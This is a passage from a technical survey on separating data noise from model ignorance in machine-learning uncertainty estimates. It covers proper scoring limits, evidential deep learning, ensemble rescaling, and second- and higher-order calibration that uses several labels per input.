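The belief affects the expected loss only through m. For example, one forecaster might be certain that a coin is fair, while another knows that it has either two heads or two tails and considers both equally likely. For both, m is 0.5, so each report has the same expected loss for one forecaster as for the other. If a loss makes it best for the first forecaster to report certainty that the coin is fair, the second also does best by claiming that certainty.

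So no loss on single labels can be strictly proper for second-order reports. Bengs and colleagues also state a stronger theorem, that for two broad types of loss an honest report can do worse than a dishonest one. One type consists of losses that are lower whenever the report gives the observed label a higher average probability. The theorem is too strong for this type, which includes the Brier score of the average, (m − y)², because an honest report never has a worse expected Brier score than a dishonest one. But this score depends only on the average, so a forecaster can keep the average the same and claim any amount of ignorance without affecting the score.

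The other type penalizes very concentrated reports so heavily that a vaguer report can score better even though it gives the observed label a lower average probability. A forecaster who knows the true probability may then get a better score by pretending to be unsure.

Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the data, because a second-order report is about f*(x) but the label is only one draw from f*(x). Scoring the report in the usual way would require a sample of different values of f*(x) for the same input, but there is only one. They conclude that any statement of ignorance must rest on a prior, as in Bayesian inference. This reasoning applies to a single input. Over a level set f*(x) does vary, and second-order calibration, which the next section covers, uses this variation.

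### What the usual losses reward instead

A year earlier, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, had examined the losses that developers actually use. The simplest takes an ordinary loss and averages it over the probabilities θ in the second-order report. For the Brier score, this gives

E[(θ − y)²] = (m − y)² + Var(θ).

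A report's variance adds to the loss whatever the label is, so the best report always has zero variance. After three coin tosses with two heads, the best report is complete certainty that the chance of heads is 2/3. The best report also has zero variance under log loss, and for any number of tosses.

Developers therefore add a penalty for departing from the uniform distribution, which represents complete ignorance:

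loss = average of E[L(θ, y)] over the data + λ · KL(R ‖ uniform).

The weight λ now determines how uncertain the best report is. For a coin and the log loss, the best report is the posterior that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have after 1/λ tosses with the same share of heads. With λ = 0.01 and half heads, its standard deviation is 0.05, whether the coin was actually tossed ten times or ten million. Setting λ to 1/n would give the correct posterior for n tosses, but then whoever chooses λ decides how uncertain the report is. For wrist scans that each occur once, nobody knows which n to use, because it depends on how far similar scans count as repeats.

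Bengs and colleagues set two requirements: the reported uncertainty should shrink, on average, as data accumulate, and it should vanish in the limit. They prove that a λ that is too small violates the first requirement and one that is too large violates the second. They also simulated a fair coin with the Brier score. The table shows the entropy of the best report, where 0 means complete certainty and 9.97 complete ignorance:

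| λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

After ten tosses, changing λ alone can move the result from complete certainty to almost complete ignorance. For the larger values of λ, the entropy falls as tosses accumulate, which the formula above would not produce. The figures are consistent with a penalty applied once to the whole series of tosses, like a Bayesian prior, rather than once per toss.

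The results were almost the same for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. At λ = 0.1, the entropy was 7.52 after 10 tosses and 1.55 after 100,000. But the same number of tosses determines this coin's probability of heads more than twice as precisely as a fair coin's, so the reports should have been narrower.

### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning uses these losses to train one network to output a second-order distribution directly. For K classes, the network outputs K positive numbers, m_1 to m_K, which are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. If m_0 is their sum, the probability of class k has mean p = m_k / m_0 and variance p(1 − p) / (m_0 + 1).

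With two classes, the outputs (1, 1) give the uniform distribution over all probabilities. The outputs (5, 5) give an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and (50, 50) give the same average with a standard deviation of 0.05. Researchers call m_0 the number of pseudo-counts because it acts like a count of labels already seen. The method is attractive because one network provides both the prediction and an ignorance estimate, whereas an ensemble needs several.

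The labels determine the ratio of the outputs but not their sum. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) lists 16 evidential methods. Ten average the loss over the second-order distribution, which on its own would push m_0 towards infinity. The other six compute the loss of the average prediction, which for two classes is the same for outputs of (5, 5) and (50, 50). In both cases, the penalty has to determine how much ignorance the network reports.

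Five of those six methods predict numbers instead of classes, and their loss depends on more than the average. But it still doesn't determine how much of the uncertainty is noise and how much is ignorance. In the best-known version, by Amini and colleagues, a noise variance of 1 with an ignorance variance of 1 can produce exactly the same predictive distribution as a noise variance of 0.5 with an ignorance variance of 1.5, and so the same loss before the penalty.

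Jürgens and colleagues check a model's reported ignorance against a reference distribution, which describes how much an ordinary network's predictions would vary if it were retrained on fresh data sets of the same size. They conclude from theory and experiments on classification, regression and count data that evidential methods do not represent this variation faithfully. The values these methods report are meaningful only relative to one another.

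A relative value is enough for some uses, such as flagging unusual inputs or choosing which examples to label next, which is why evidential networks can do well at these tasks even if their numbers are wrong. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) find that the ignorance these methods learn does not vanish even with infinite data, and that the methods are better understood as detectors of unusual inputs. They suggest that adding genuine model uncertainty could help but would require more computation.

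### Testing a set of classifiers

Labels might show that a model expresses the wrong amount of ignorance, even if they cannot reward the right amount. One approach treats an ensemble as a set of candidate classifiers, where a wider set expresses more ignorance. In 2023 Mortier and colleagues proposed calling such a set calibrated if some weighted average of its members is calibrated. In 2025 Jürgens and colleagues proposed a test that lets the weights vary with the input.

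A set that fails this newer test is too narrow, unless the failure is due to sampling error. The true probabilities f*(x) are calibrated, so if they always lay within the range of the members' predictions, some choice of weights would reproduce them and the set would pass.

Failing the test proves less when the weights must be the same for every input. Suppose f*(x) is 0.9 for all patients. One classifier predicts 0.9 for children and 0.5 for adults, and the other does the opposite. Every fixed weighting gives at least one group a prediction below 0.9, so the set fails even though, for each patient, one of the two classifiers is right.

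Passing is little evidence that the set has the right width. A set that contains the constant predictions 0 and 1 always passes, because a weighted average of the two can equal the overall label frequency. If the weights may vary with x, the average can equal any classifier, including f*(x). A set whose only member always predicts 50% also passes in all three of the earlier X-ray cases, including case B, where every f*(x) is 0 or 1. A developer whose ensemble fails could make it pass by adding members with extreme predictions, which would widen the set without adding information.

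### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a check on the stated variance itself. "Epistemic calibration" groups inputs by their whole second-order prediction instead of only its average. Let P be the frequency of label 1 in a group, and let φ be a probability drawn from the group's second-order prediction. The criterion is

E[(P − φ)²] = Var(φ).

The idea is that the individual models should miss the observed frequency by as much as they disagree with one another. Hoarau proves that the criterion holds exactly when P equals the average of φ. The proof uses the identity

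E[(P − φ)²] = Var(φ) + (P − average of φ)².

The variance therefore appears on both sides of the criterion and cancels. Hoarau presents the criterion as evidence that the stated ignorance can be trusted, but the paper's own proposition implies that it cannot test the size of the variance at all. The following table applies it to a group of scans in which half the patients need a cast:

| Members' predictions | Stated variance | Average squared distance from 0.5 | Criterion met? |
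|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.01 | No |

The first three ensembles pass whether every f*(x) is 0.5 or half of the values are 0 and half are 1, even though their stated ignorance ranges from none to the maximum. The last ensemble fails only because its average is wrong.

Epistemic calibration is still stricter than ordinary calibration, because it uses smaller groups. Suppose an ensemble's average prediction is 0.5 for 1,000 scans. For half of these scans the members agree, and 70% of the patients need a cast. For the other half the members disagree, and only 30% need one. The average is calibrated over all 1,000 scans but wrong in each half, so the ensemble fails epistemic calibration. The check detects when the amount of disagreement helps predict the label beyond what the average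 prediction does. Correcting the averages to 0.7 and 0.3 would fix this without changing the stated variances.

Hoarau defines the expected epistemic calibration error (EECE) to measure departures from the criterion. EECE sorts test cases into bins by all the members' predictions at once, takes the absolute difference between the two sides of the criterion in each bin, and averages these differences. If the bins are narrow enough, then by the identity EECE reduces to the squared calibration error of the average prediction within these finer groups.

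In wide bins, EECE can be large even when the members' average prediction is correct for every input. For example, a bin might contain two equally common kinds of input. One member predicts 0 for the first kind and 1 for the second, and the other member predicts the reverse. Their average prediction is 0.5 for both kinds, with a stated variance of 0.25, and it is correct because half the labels of each kind are 1. But each member's own predictions also average 0.5 over the whole bin, which matches the label frequency, so the members' estimated squared error is zero and the EECE is 0.25.

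Hoarau tested several methods on ten two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, such as telling trucks from everything else. An auto-encoder first compressed the images, and the EECE used 100 bins. These are the ranges over the ten tasks for the methods that the criterion suits, with one method split in two:

| Method | ECE | EECE |
|---|---|---|
| DropConnect (switches off random connections) | 0.01–0.03 | 0.00 |
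| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.01–0.02 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.01–0.04 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Bayesian network (Laplace approximation) | 0.03–0.07 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.01–0.04 | 0.03–0.04 |
| Bayesian logistic regression, nine tasks | 0.01–0.02 | 0.00 |
| Bayesian logistic regression, trucks | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The poor average result of Bayesian logistic regression comes entirely from the truck task, where the ordinary ECE also showed a problem. Hoarau attributes the poor average to the model's linear decision boundary being too simple for complex images, but the boundary was just as simple in the nine tasks where the EECE was 0.00.

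The random forest's EECE is surprisingly high for its ECE. A uniform gap of 0.04 between prediction and frequency would give a squared error of only 0.0016. The finer groups may have exposed errors that cancel out in the ECE, but wide bins could also be the cause, since single trees often give erratic predictions. Neither explanation would show that the forest's stated ignorance was wrong.

### Rescaling an ensemble's two estimates

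To adjust an ensemble's noise and ignorance estimates separately, *JUCAL* applies two constants to the members' raw scores. Write z_m for the scores of member m and z̄ for their average over all members. The adjusted scores are

(z̄ + c₂ · (z_m − z̄)) / c₁.

The constant c₁ is a temperature that mainly changes the noise estimate, and c₂ scales the disagreement between members. The method uses the pair that gives the average prediction the lowest log loss on held-out labels, so the labels can determine the constants only through the constants' effect on that average.

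Take an ensemble with two members and two classes, and keep c₁ at 1. For one input the members' scores for "cast" relative to "no cast" are −2 and 2, and for another they are 1 and 5. Changing c₂ has these effects:

| c₂ | Average prediction, scores −2 and 2 | Ignorance estimate, scores −2 and 2 | Average prediction, scores 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 bits | 0.86 |
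| 3 | 0.50 | 0.98 bits | 0.52 |

For the first input, the ignorance estimate rises from zero to almost the maximum while the average prediction stays at 0.50. The log loss doesn't change, so this input's label gives no information about c₂. The second input's label does give some information, because a larger c₂ makes the average prediction less confident. If the ensemble is often wrong where its members disagree, the method will produce a larger c₂.

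The fit can therefore determine how much less confident the ensemble should be where its members disagree than where they agree. A single temperature applied to the average prediction cannot make this correction. But the correction applies only to total uncertainty, because a different set of members with the same average predictions would have the same log loss, even if they split that uncertainty differently between noise and ignorance.

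The measured improvements are also mostly in total uncertainty. *JUCAL* tested its method on ensembles of fine-tuned language models on six text classification tasks, each with a full training set and one a tenth of the size. Compared with existing calibration methods, it reduced log loss by up to 15%. It also reduced by up to 20% the number of labels needed to include the right one with high probability, usually 99%. On most of the data sets, an adjusted ensemble of 5 models did better than a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50, with about a tenth of the computation per prediction.

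One experiment examined how ensembles divide their uncertainty into ignorance and data noise. Ignorance should fall when a model has more training examples, while data noise should not. The ignorance estimate was lower with the full training sets than with the small ones on all six tasks for ensembles of 50 models, and on five of the six for ensembles of 5. The noise estimate showed no consistent decrease. These results support the direction in which the estimates changed but not their size, and the researchers found the values noisy and hard to compare between data sets.

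## What becomes possible when each input has several labels?

With two labels per scan, we can tell the three X-ray cases apart. The classifier predicts 50% in all of them, but f*(x) is always 0.5 in case A, 1 or 0 in case B, and 0.7 or 0.3 in case C. If two doctors judge each scan independently, both say "cast" with probability f*(x)². In case C, this probability is 0.49 for half of the scans and 0.09 for the other half, so it averages 0.29.

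| Case | Both say "cast" | Doctors disagree | Both say "no cast" | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The covariance is the chance that both labels are "cast" minus 0.25, which is what that chance would be if the two labels were independent. It equals the average of f*(x)² minus the square of the average of f*(x), which is the variance of f*(x) within the group. That variance is the grouping loss, and having one label per input gives only a lower bound on it.

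The pairs of labels also measure data noise. Half the rate at which the two labels disagree is the average of f*(x)(1 − f*(x)), which is the noise term of the Brier score. The noise is therefore 0.25 in case A, 0 in case B and 0.21 in case C.

Ten scans are usually enough to tell case A from case B, because in case A all ten pairs of doctors would agree only about once in 1,000 tries. Telling case A from case C takes more scans. Among 1,000 scans, the doctors would disagree on about 500 in case A and 420 in case C, and chance would typically shift each number by only about 16.

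### Second-order calibration

Johnson and colleagues define second-order calibration for a model that outputs a mean m and a variance v for each input. Among inputs that the model does not distinguish, m must equal the average of f*(x) and v must equal the variance of f*(x). With more than two classes, a table of variances and covariances replaces v.

Their central theorem turns this into ordinary calibration. Treat the pair of labels as a single outcome. A model that states m and v then implies these probabilities:

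- both labels positive: m² + v
- one of each: 2(m − m² − v)
- both negative: (1 − m)² + v

The pair probabilities determine m and v, and vice versa, so a model is second-order calibrated exactly when its pair probabilities are calibrated. Anyone with pairs of labels can check this.

The check catches errors that can't be detected with one label per input. Suppose an ensemble in case A has one member that predicts 0 for every scan and another that predicts 1. Its mean is right, so it passes both ordinary calibration and Hoarau's epistemic calibration. But its variance of 0.25 implies that both doctors will say "cast" for half of the scans, when they do so for only a quarter.

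Pairs of labels also remove the obstacle that Bengs and colleagues found to rewarding forecasters for reporting their ignorance honestly. In the earlier coin example, the two forecasters agree about a single toss but not about two. The one who is certain that the coin is fair gives two heads a probability of 0.25, and the one who knows that both sides are the same gives it 0.5. A proper scoring rule applied to the pair therefore rewards each for an honest report. It can reward honesty only about the mean and the variance, because reports with the same mean and variance imply the same probabilities for the pair.

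### Using one label to predict the other

To train such a model, a developer collects two independent labels for each input and minimizes the log loss of the pair. The network can predict the first label from the input alone, then the second from the input and the first label. Seeing the first label doesn't improve the second prediction if the network has learned f*(x), but it does help if the network has grouped inputs with different probabilities, because the label is then evidence of which kind of input the network has received.

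In case C, a calibrated network gives the first "cast" a probability of 0.5. After one "cast", the probability of another is 0.29/0.5 = 0.58. The stated variance follows from the size of this increase:

v = P(first label is y) × [P(second label is y, given that the first is y) − P(first label is y)].

For case C, this is 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04. In case B, the probability of a second "cast" rises to 1 and the variance is 0.25, while in case A the probability stays the same and the variance is 0.

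Once trained, the model can be used without any labels. The program inserts a possible answer as though it were the first label and measures how much the probability of the same answer rises. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student peeking at a neighbour's exam paper, which helps only if the student does not know the answer.

### Confidence intervals for the true probability

Pairs of labels also lift Barber's limit on confidence intervals for f*(x). If a model is calibrated on pairs, then for any β between 0 and 1, at most a fraction β of the inputs have an f*(x) further from the prediction than

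√(v/β).

For a stated variance of 0.0004 and β = 5%, this distance is 0.09, so at least 95% of the inputs have a true probability within 0.09 of the prediction. In case C, the same formula with β = 10% gives 0.63, so the interval includes every possible probability, even though every f*(x) is within 0.2 of the prediction. The interval is informative only when the variance is small. Even then, up to a fraction β of the inputs may fall outside it, and any particular scan may be one of them.

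Real models are not perfectly calibrated on pairs, so Johnson and colleagues add a correction for two-class problems that works for any model and any f*. It uses held-out inputs with two labels each. For every input, the method multiplies the two residuals:

(Y₁ − p)(Y₂ − p),

where p is the prediction. Because the labels are independent, this product equals (f*(x) − p)² on average, the squared error at that input. Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE has to multiply the residuals of two different inputs, so its result is only approximate.

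Dividing each product by the stated variance and averaging the results gives the ratio of actual to stated error. Suppose a model's stated variance in case C is 0.004, a tenth of the correct value. The ratio is then 10, and the interval becomes √10 times as wide, which matches the interval the correct variance would have given. The method uses an upper confidence limit for the ratio to allow for chance, and it raises very small stated variances to a chosen minimum. A lower minimum permits shorter intervals but requires more data. In the paper's illustration, the minimum was 0.02² and the held-out set had a million pairs.

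### A test on photographs with fifty labels each

Testing a stated variance requires inputs for which f*(x) is approximately known. CIFAR-10H comes close to providing them because more than 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the label frequencies for each image are used to estimate f*(x).

Johnson and colleagues first trained their networks on CIFAR-10 images outside CIFAR-10H, with three labels each. They then used half of CIFAR-10H for further training and half for testing. The paired models learned to predict two randomly chosen labels together, while the other methods received the same two labels as separate examples. In a harder version of the task, they added classes and scrambled the pixels in the middle of each image so that the networks would fit less well.

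The table compares the variance each method predicted with its actual squared error, both summed over the classes. SNGP is a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process.

| Method | Stated, standard task | Actual, standard task | Stated, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
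| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network, paired labels | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP, paired labels | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's squared error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its ordinary calibration error stayed at 0.03 and the disagreement between its members did not change. Someone who monitored only those two numbers would have missed the increase in error.

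The two SNGP rows isolate the effect of pairing. On the standard task, both versions classified 94.9% of the images correctly and had the same squared error. The version with pairs estimated that error accurately, but the version without pairs estimated it at less than a tenth of its actual value.

The averages could match by chance even if the stated variance was too high for some images and too low for others. So the researchers also sorted the predictions into 100 bins and compared the stated and actual error in each. The paired SNGP had an average gap of 0.009 on the standard task and 0.011 on the harder one, compared with 0.039 and 0.134 for the ensemble. The paired models sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage them.

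### Answers in words

A language model can phrase one fact in many ways, so a low probability for a particular answer may reflect only the variety of wordings. Pairs of answers can separate this variety from ignorance. Johnson and colleagues use the ratio

P(first answer is y) / P(second answer is y, given that the first is y).

Suppose a model has not learned a certain digit of π and gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%, and that 5% of correct answers spell the digit out as a word. The model then gives the answer "seven" a probability of 0.5%. After it is shown that answer, it gives "seven" a probability of 5%, because only the wording is still uncertain. The first probability divided by the second is 0.1, the model's chance of having the right digit. If the model has learned the digit, both probabilities are 5% and the ratio is 1.

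If the model is calibrated on pairs, the share of its answers that the true source would never give is at most one minus the average ratio. A developer who wants fewer than 5% of such answers can have the model respond only when the ratio is above 0.95.

The researchers tested this with a small, 19-million-parameter language model trained on true statements about the digits of π. Early digits came up more often than late ones, so the model learned them better. The statements varied in content as well as style, and some gave only the digit's parity or the number of letters in its name. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, the answer that spelled out "seven" had a ratio of 0.09. The answer that the name has five letters had a ratio of 0.28, close to the correct 0.3 (three of the ten digit names have five letters).

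They then drew 120 answers for each of the first 3,000 digits. Within groups of answers with similar ratios, the share of false answers was usually slightly below the theoretical limit. Discarding answers by this ratio left no more false ones than other common filters, which used the probability of the wording or grouped answers by meaning.

But the model was not perfectly calibrated. Some ratios were above 1, which is impossible under perfect calibration, and a few reached 10,000 or more, mostly when the first answer was garbled. The researchers suggest rejecting answers with ratios far from 1 in either direction. Calibration over all possible pairs of sentences is hard to achieve, and a test on ten digits and a few dozen phrasings does not show that a large model would achieve it.

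In another experiment, a model learned to imitate experts who crossed a frozen lake on a grid and always avoided an unsafe patch. The model could see the patch only half the time, and plain imitation would have led it to cross at random when the patch was hidden. Each training example paired two expert paths with the patch in the same place, so one path helped predict the other. With the ratio as a filter, the model crossed the lake when it could see the patch and walked around the lake when it could not.

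### Correcting a finished model

A developer can check or correct a model that already outputs a mean m and a variance v without training on pairs of labels. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) defines a second-order calibration error with two parts. The first is the average gap between m and the frequency of positive labels, and the second is the average gap between m² + v and the frequency with which both labels are positive.

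Recalibration replaces the stated values with the observed ones. Suppose a model states a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01 for a group of scans. If half of the first labels are "cast" and both labels are "cast" for 29% of the scans, the corrected variance is 0.29 − 0.5² = 0.04. The correction cannot distinguish between scans within the group, but it gives the right figure for how much they differ.

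Estimating the frequencies is difficult for the same reason as estimating ECE, which is that a model rarely gives exactly the same output twice. Ciosek and colleagues add a little random noise to both of the model's outputs. This makes the frequencies change smoothly with the outputs, so simple polynomial curves can fit them. They prove that the error of the estimate then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs, apart from a logarithmic factor, and that no method can shrink it faster than 1/√n. The guarantee covers only the model with the added noise, so people would have to use that version.

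### More than two labels

Two labels per scan are enough to estimate the mean and variance of f*(x) within a group, but groups with the same mean and variance can still have different distributions of f*(x). In a new case D, f*(x) is 0.5 for 84% of the scans, 1 for 8% and 0 for 8%. The mean is 0.5 and the variance 0.04, as in case C, so pairs of labels have the same distribution in both cases. But the average entropy of f*(x) is 0.88 bits in case C and 0.84 bits in case D. Three labels per scan can't distinguish the cases either, because both distributions are symmetric around 0.5. Four labels can, because all four doctors say "cast" for 12.4% of the scans in case C and 13.3% in case D.

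Ahdritz and colleagues therefore extend the idea to any number of labels. A k-snapshot is a set of k labels drawn independently for the same input. A model has kth-order calibration if, within each level set, k-snapshots occur with the frequencies it predicts. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and with k = 2 second-order calibration. As k grows, it approaches higher-order calibration, in which the whole second-order prediction matches the distribution of f*(x) over the level set.

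Their main theorem says what this achieves. If a model is higher-order calibrated, the standard entropy split is correct for each level set:

- The average entropy of the second-order prediction equals the average data noise of the inputs.
- The remaining uncertainty equals the average divergence of f*(x) from the level set's mean, which is the model's ignorance.

The theorem requires no assumptions about f* or the type of model, and it holds for other measures of entropy too. A higher-order calibrated ensemble or Bayesian model would have the same guarantee, however it was trained.

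The guarantee applies only to averages over a level set. Suppose half the scans in a level set have an f*(x) of 0.5, a quarter have 1 and a quarter have 0. The model correctly reports 0.5 bits of noise and 0.5 bits of ignorance for the level set as a whole, and it reports the same split for every scan in it. But the scans with an f*(x) of 0.5 have 1 bit of noise and the others have none, so 0.5 bits is wrong for every individual scan. A model that puts all inputs into one level set can also be higher-order calibrated, just as a constant prediction can be calibrated in the ordinary sense.

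### When two labels are enough

The number of labels needed per input to estimate noise depends on how noise is measured. Under the Brier score, the noise is f*(x)(1 − f*(x)), or f*(x) − f*(x)². Two labels per input are enough to estimate the average of each term, so second-order calibration is sufficient. About 740 pairs of labels are enough to estimate the disagreement rate in a level set to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

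Because Shannon entropy contains a logarithm, no fixed number of labels per input determines its average exactly. Ahdritz and colleagues approximate the entropy with polynomials in f*(x). A k-snapshot gives the average of every power of f*(x) up to the kth, so a larger k allows a closer approximation. In their bound, the number of labels per input grows roughly as ε^−1.4, where ε is the allowed error, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of labels per input.

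More labels also narrow the intervals for f*(x). In case C, the 90% interval computed from the variance extends 0.63 to either side of the prediction. With four labels per input, we can instead use the fourth power of the deviations, which gives an interval that extends only 0.36.

### Calibrating with snapshots

One way to achieve kth-order calibration is to train a network to predict whole snapshots. Ahdritz and colleagues also give a method that leaves the original classifier unchanged:

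1. Sort a separate set of inputs into groups by the classifier's prediction, for example all scans that receive between 0.60 and 0.65.
2. Collect k independent labels for each of these inputs and compute their frequencies. Three "cast" labels out of four become 0.75.
3. For any new input in the group, output the whole collection of frequencies as the second-order prediction.

When k is small, the label frequencies make inputs look less noisy than they are. In case A with two labels per scan, half of the pairs agree, and those scans appear to have no noise, so the average entropy is 0.5 bits when the true value is 1 bit. The average rises to 0.83 bits with five labels and 0.92 with ten. The missing noise is counted as ignorance. For the Brier measure, multiplying the average noise by k/(k − 1) removes this bias.

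The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10H, with half of the images for calibration and half for testing. They sorted the images into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence. They also used FER+, a collection of about 36,000 pictures of faces in which ten people labelled the emotion in each. The table shows the average error of the noise estimate, as Ahdritz and colleagues report it:

| Labels per image | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
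|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 |
| 4 | not reported | 0.139 |
| 5 | 0.158 | not reported |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 0.026 | not reported |

An ensemble of eight networks had an error of 0.308 on CIFAR-10H, about the same as the method with two labels. This is consistent with the success of paired labels in the earlier experiment, which tested the variance, a quantity that two labels determine. The measure here is Shannon entropy, which the frequencies of two labels badly underestimate.

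The CIFAR-10H figures are hard to interpret in absolute terms. The paper reports an average noise of 0.17 for its images, so estimating zero for every image would give an error of 0.17, which is lower than the method's error with two labels. Either the two figures use different scales or weights, or one of them is wrong. The FER+ figures are consistent, since the average noise is 0.6 and using a single label per image, which amounts to estimating zero noise, gives an error of 0.615.

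Some of the drop in error as k grows is inevitable, because the snapshots are drawn from the same ten or fifty labels that make up an image's "true" distribution. The experiments show that an estimate from a few labels approaches the estimate from all of them, but cannot show how far even fifty labels are from f*(x).

On FER+, training a network directly on snapshots worked less well than the method that leaves the classifier unchanged. With four labels per image, its error was 0.355, compared with 0.139, although its accuracy was slightly higher (81.9% against 80.2%). The two methods grouped the images differently, so the comparison is not exact.

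The images with the highest share of ignorance mostly showed objects at odd angles or in tight crops. People recognized them easily, so a better network could too. The images with the highest share of noise were mostly blurred or otherwise unclear.

### The cost of many classes

The theoretical guarantees weaken quickly as the number of classes grows. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a model with kth-order calibration is also higher-order calibrated, up to an additional error of at most

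(number of classes) / (2√k).

With ten classes this is 5/√k, or about 0.71 at k = 50 labels per image. The most that two sets of label probabilities can differ on this scale is 2. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 2,500 labels per image with ten classes, or 100 with two.

The number of possible snapshots also grows with the number of classes. Because only the count of each class matters, ten labels can form 11 snapshots with two classes and 92,378 with ten. The guarantee requires a number of inputs per group proportional to the number of possible snapshots. To learn the distribution of snapshots to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 2,100 inputs per group for two classes and about 13 million for ten.

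The CIFAR-10H experiment had about 50 calibration images per group, so these guarantees do not explain its results. The guarantees are worst-case bounds for learning the whole distribution, and estimating an average noise level is much easier. Developers with many classes can also merge them into two, such as "malignant" and "benign", if the decision depends only on that difference.

### Predicting numbers

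Experimental scientists often repeat measurements anyway, so they have several values for each input. Foglia and colleagues use such data for models that predict numbers. As with classifiers, the covariance of two independent measurements of the same input shows how much the true means differ within a level set. In the earlier example, where inputs with true means of 10 and 14 receive the same prediction, the total variance is 5 and the covariance is 4, so the remaining 1 is noise.

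The model learns to predict a second measurement from the input and the first measurement. After training, it samples possible values from its prediction of the first measurement, feeds each back in as though it were a real measurement, and calculates the covariance from how the second prediction changes.

On artificial data, the ignorance estimate stayed almost the same when the researchers tripled the standard deviation of the noise. But when they trained the model on a single measurement entered twice, the estimate peaked where the noise was strongest.

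They also tried the method on two sets of laboratory data. In a wind tunnel, they measured the forces on a wing section at four air speeds between 7.3 and 14.1 metres per second, and then tested the model at 4.7. The average ignorance estimate was about 13 times as high as on the training data, although it varied widely between runs. With recordings of drone propellers, they left out all propellers with a certain number of blades:

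| Propellers left out | Share of variance explained, training | Share of variance explained, test | Increase in ignorance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blades | 0.97 | 0.77 | 139% |
| Three blades | 0.97 | 0.89 | 49% |

The smaller increase for three-bladed propellers is plausible because they lie between the two- and four-bladed ones in the training data. These tests show that the estimate rises under unfamiliar conditions, but not that its size is right. Every result in this section, including those for classifiers, depends on calibration, and Foglia and colleagues note that their theorems guarantee nothing for inputs unlike the training data.

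### Where further labels do not help

Many outcomes happen only once, so each input gets only one label. A patient either recovers or does not, and nobody can repeat a day to see whether it rains again. Ahdritz and colleagues give health outcomes as an example and regard this limit as inherent to the task.

Several doctors can label the same scan, but their labels are opinions, so f*(x) becomes the share of doctors who would say "cast", not the chance that the bone would heal badly without one. If the doctors agree on a wrong prognosis, a model that has learned their opinions perfectly will show neither noise nor ignorance.

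Repeated labels are easy to get in some settings. For example, when a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, the large model can answer the same question as often as needed, and f*(x) is its distribution of answers.

Labels must also be independent given the input. Suppose every scan is truly ambiguous, as in case A, but the second doctor sees the first opinion and copies it 20% of the time. Both then say "cast" for 30% of the scans. The covariance is 0.05, higher than in case C, so the model's uncertainty wrongly appears to come from ignorance rather than from the ambiguity of the scans.

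Separate opinions can also be dependent. Suppose two clinics see the same kinds of ambiguous scan, but doctors at one say "cast" 70% of the time and doctors at the other 30%. If both opinions on a scan come from the same clinic, their covariance is 0.04, as in case C, even though the scans do not differ. If each opinion comes from a doctor chosen at random from both clinics, the covariance is zero. Repeated measurements can be dependent too. Foglia and colleagues split each propeller recording in two and treated the halves as separate experiments, but any mistake in mounting the propeller affects both halves.

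Finally, disagreement may come from the people who label the data. If every wrist in a group is broken and each annotator independently misses 20% of fractures, the labels have an entropy of 0.72 bits. More labels from the same annotators make that estimate more precise, but it still counts as data noise even though every wrist is certainly broken. One of the noisiest CIFAR-10H images in the study by Ahdritz and colleagues was a clear photograph of a cat in someone's arms, on which the annotators had disagreed for no visible reason. A model trained on their labels can learn to predict that disagreement, but finding out whether it comes from the picture or from the annotators requires checking the photograph against another source.

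## Is the line between noise and ignorance fixed, and which decisions depend on it?

Data noise depends on which inputs a model may use, because f*(x) does. Suppose a front-view X-ray leaves every patient with a 50% chance of needing a cast, so the noise is 1 bit. A second X-ray, taken from the side, might split these patients into two equal groups with chances of 90% and 10%. With both views, the noise is 0.47 bits, so a hospital that can add the side view can remove 0.53 bits of the noise it would have with the front view alone. *JUCAL* makes the general point that measuring additional features can reduce noise, even though people call it irreducible.

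Some noise may be truly irreducible. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes noise that is irreducible only relative to a chosen model from noise that is built into the underlying theory. For instance, quantum mechanics gives only a probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, whatever anyone measures. Whether a patient needs a cast is rarely random in that sense.

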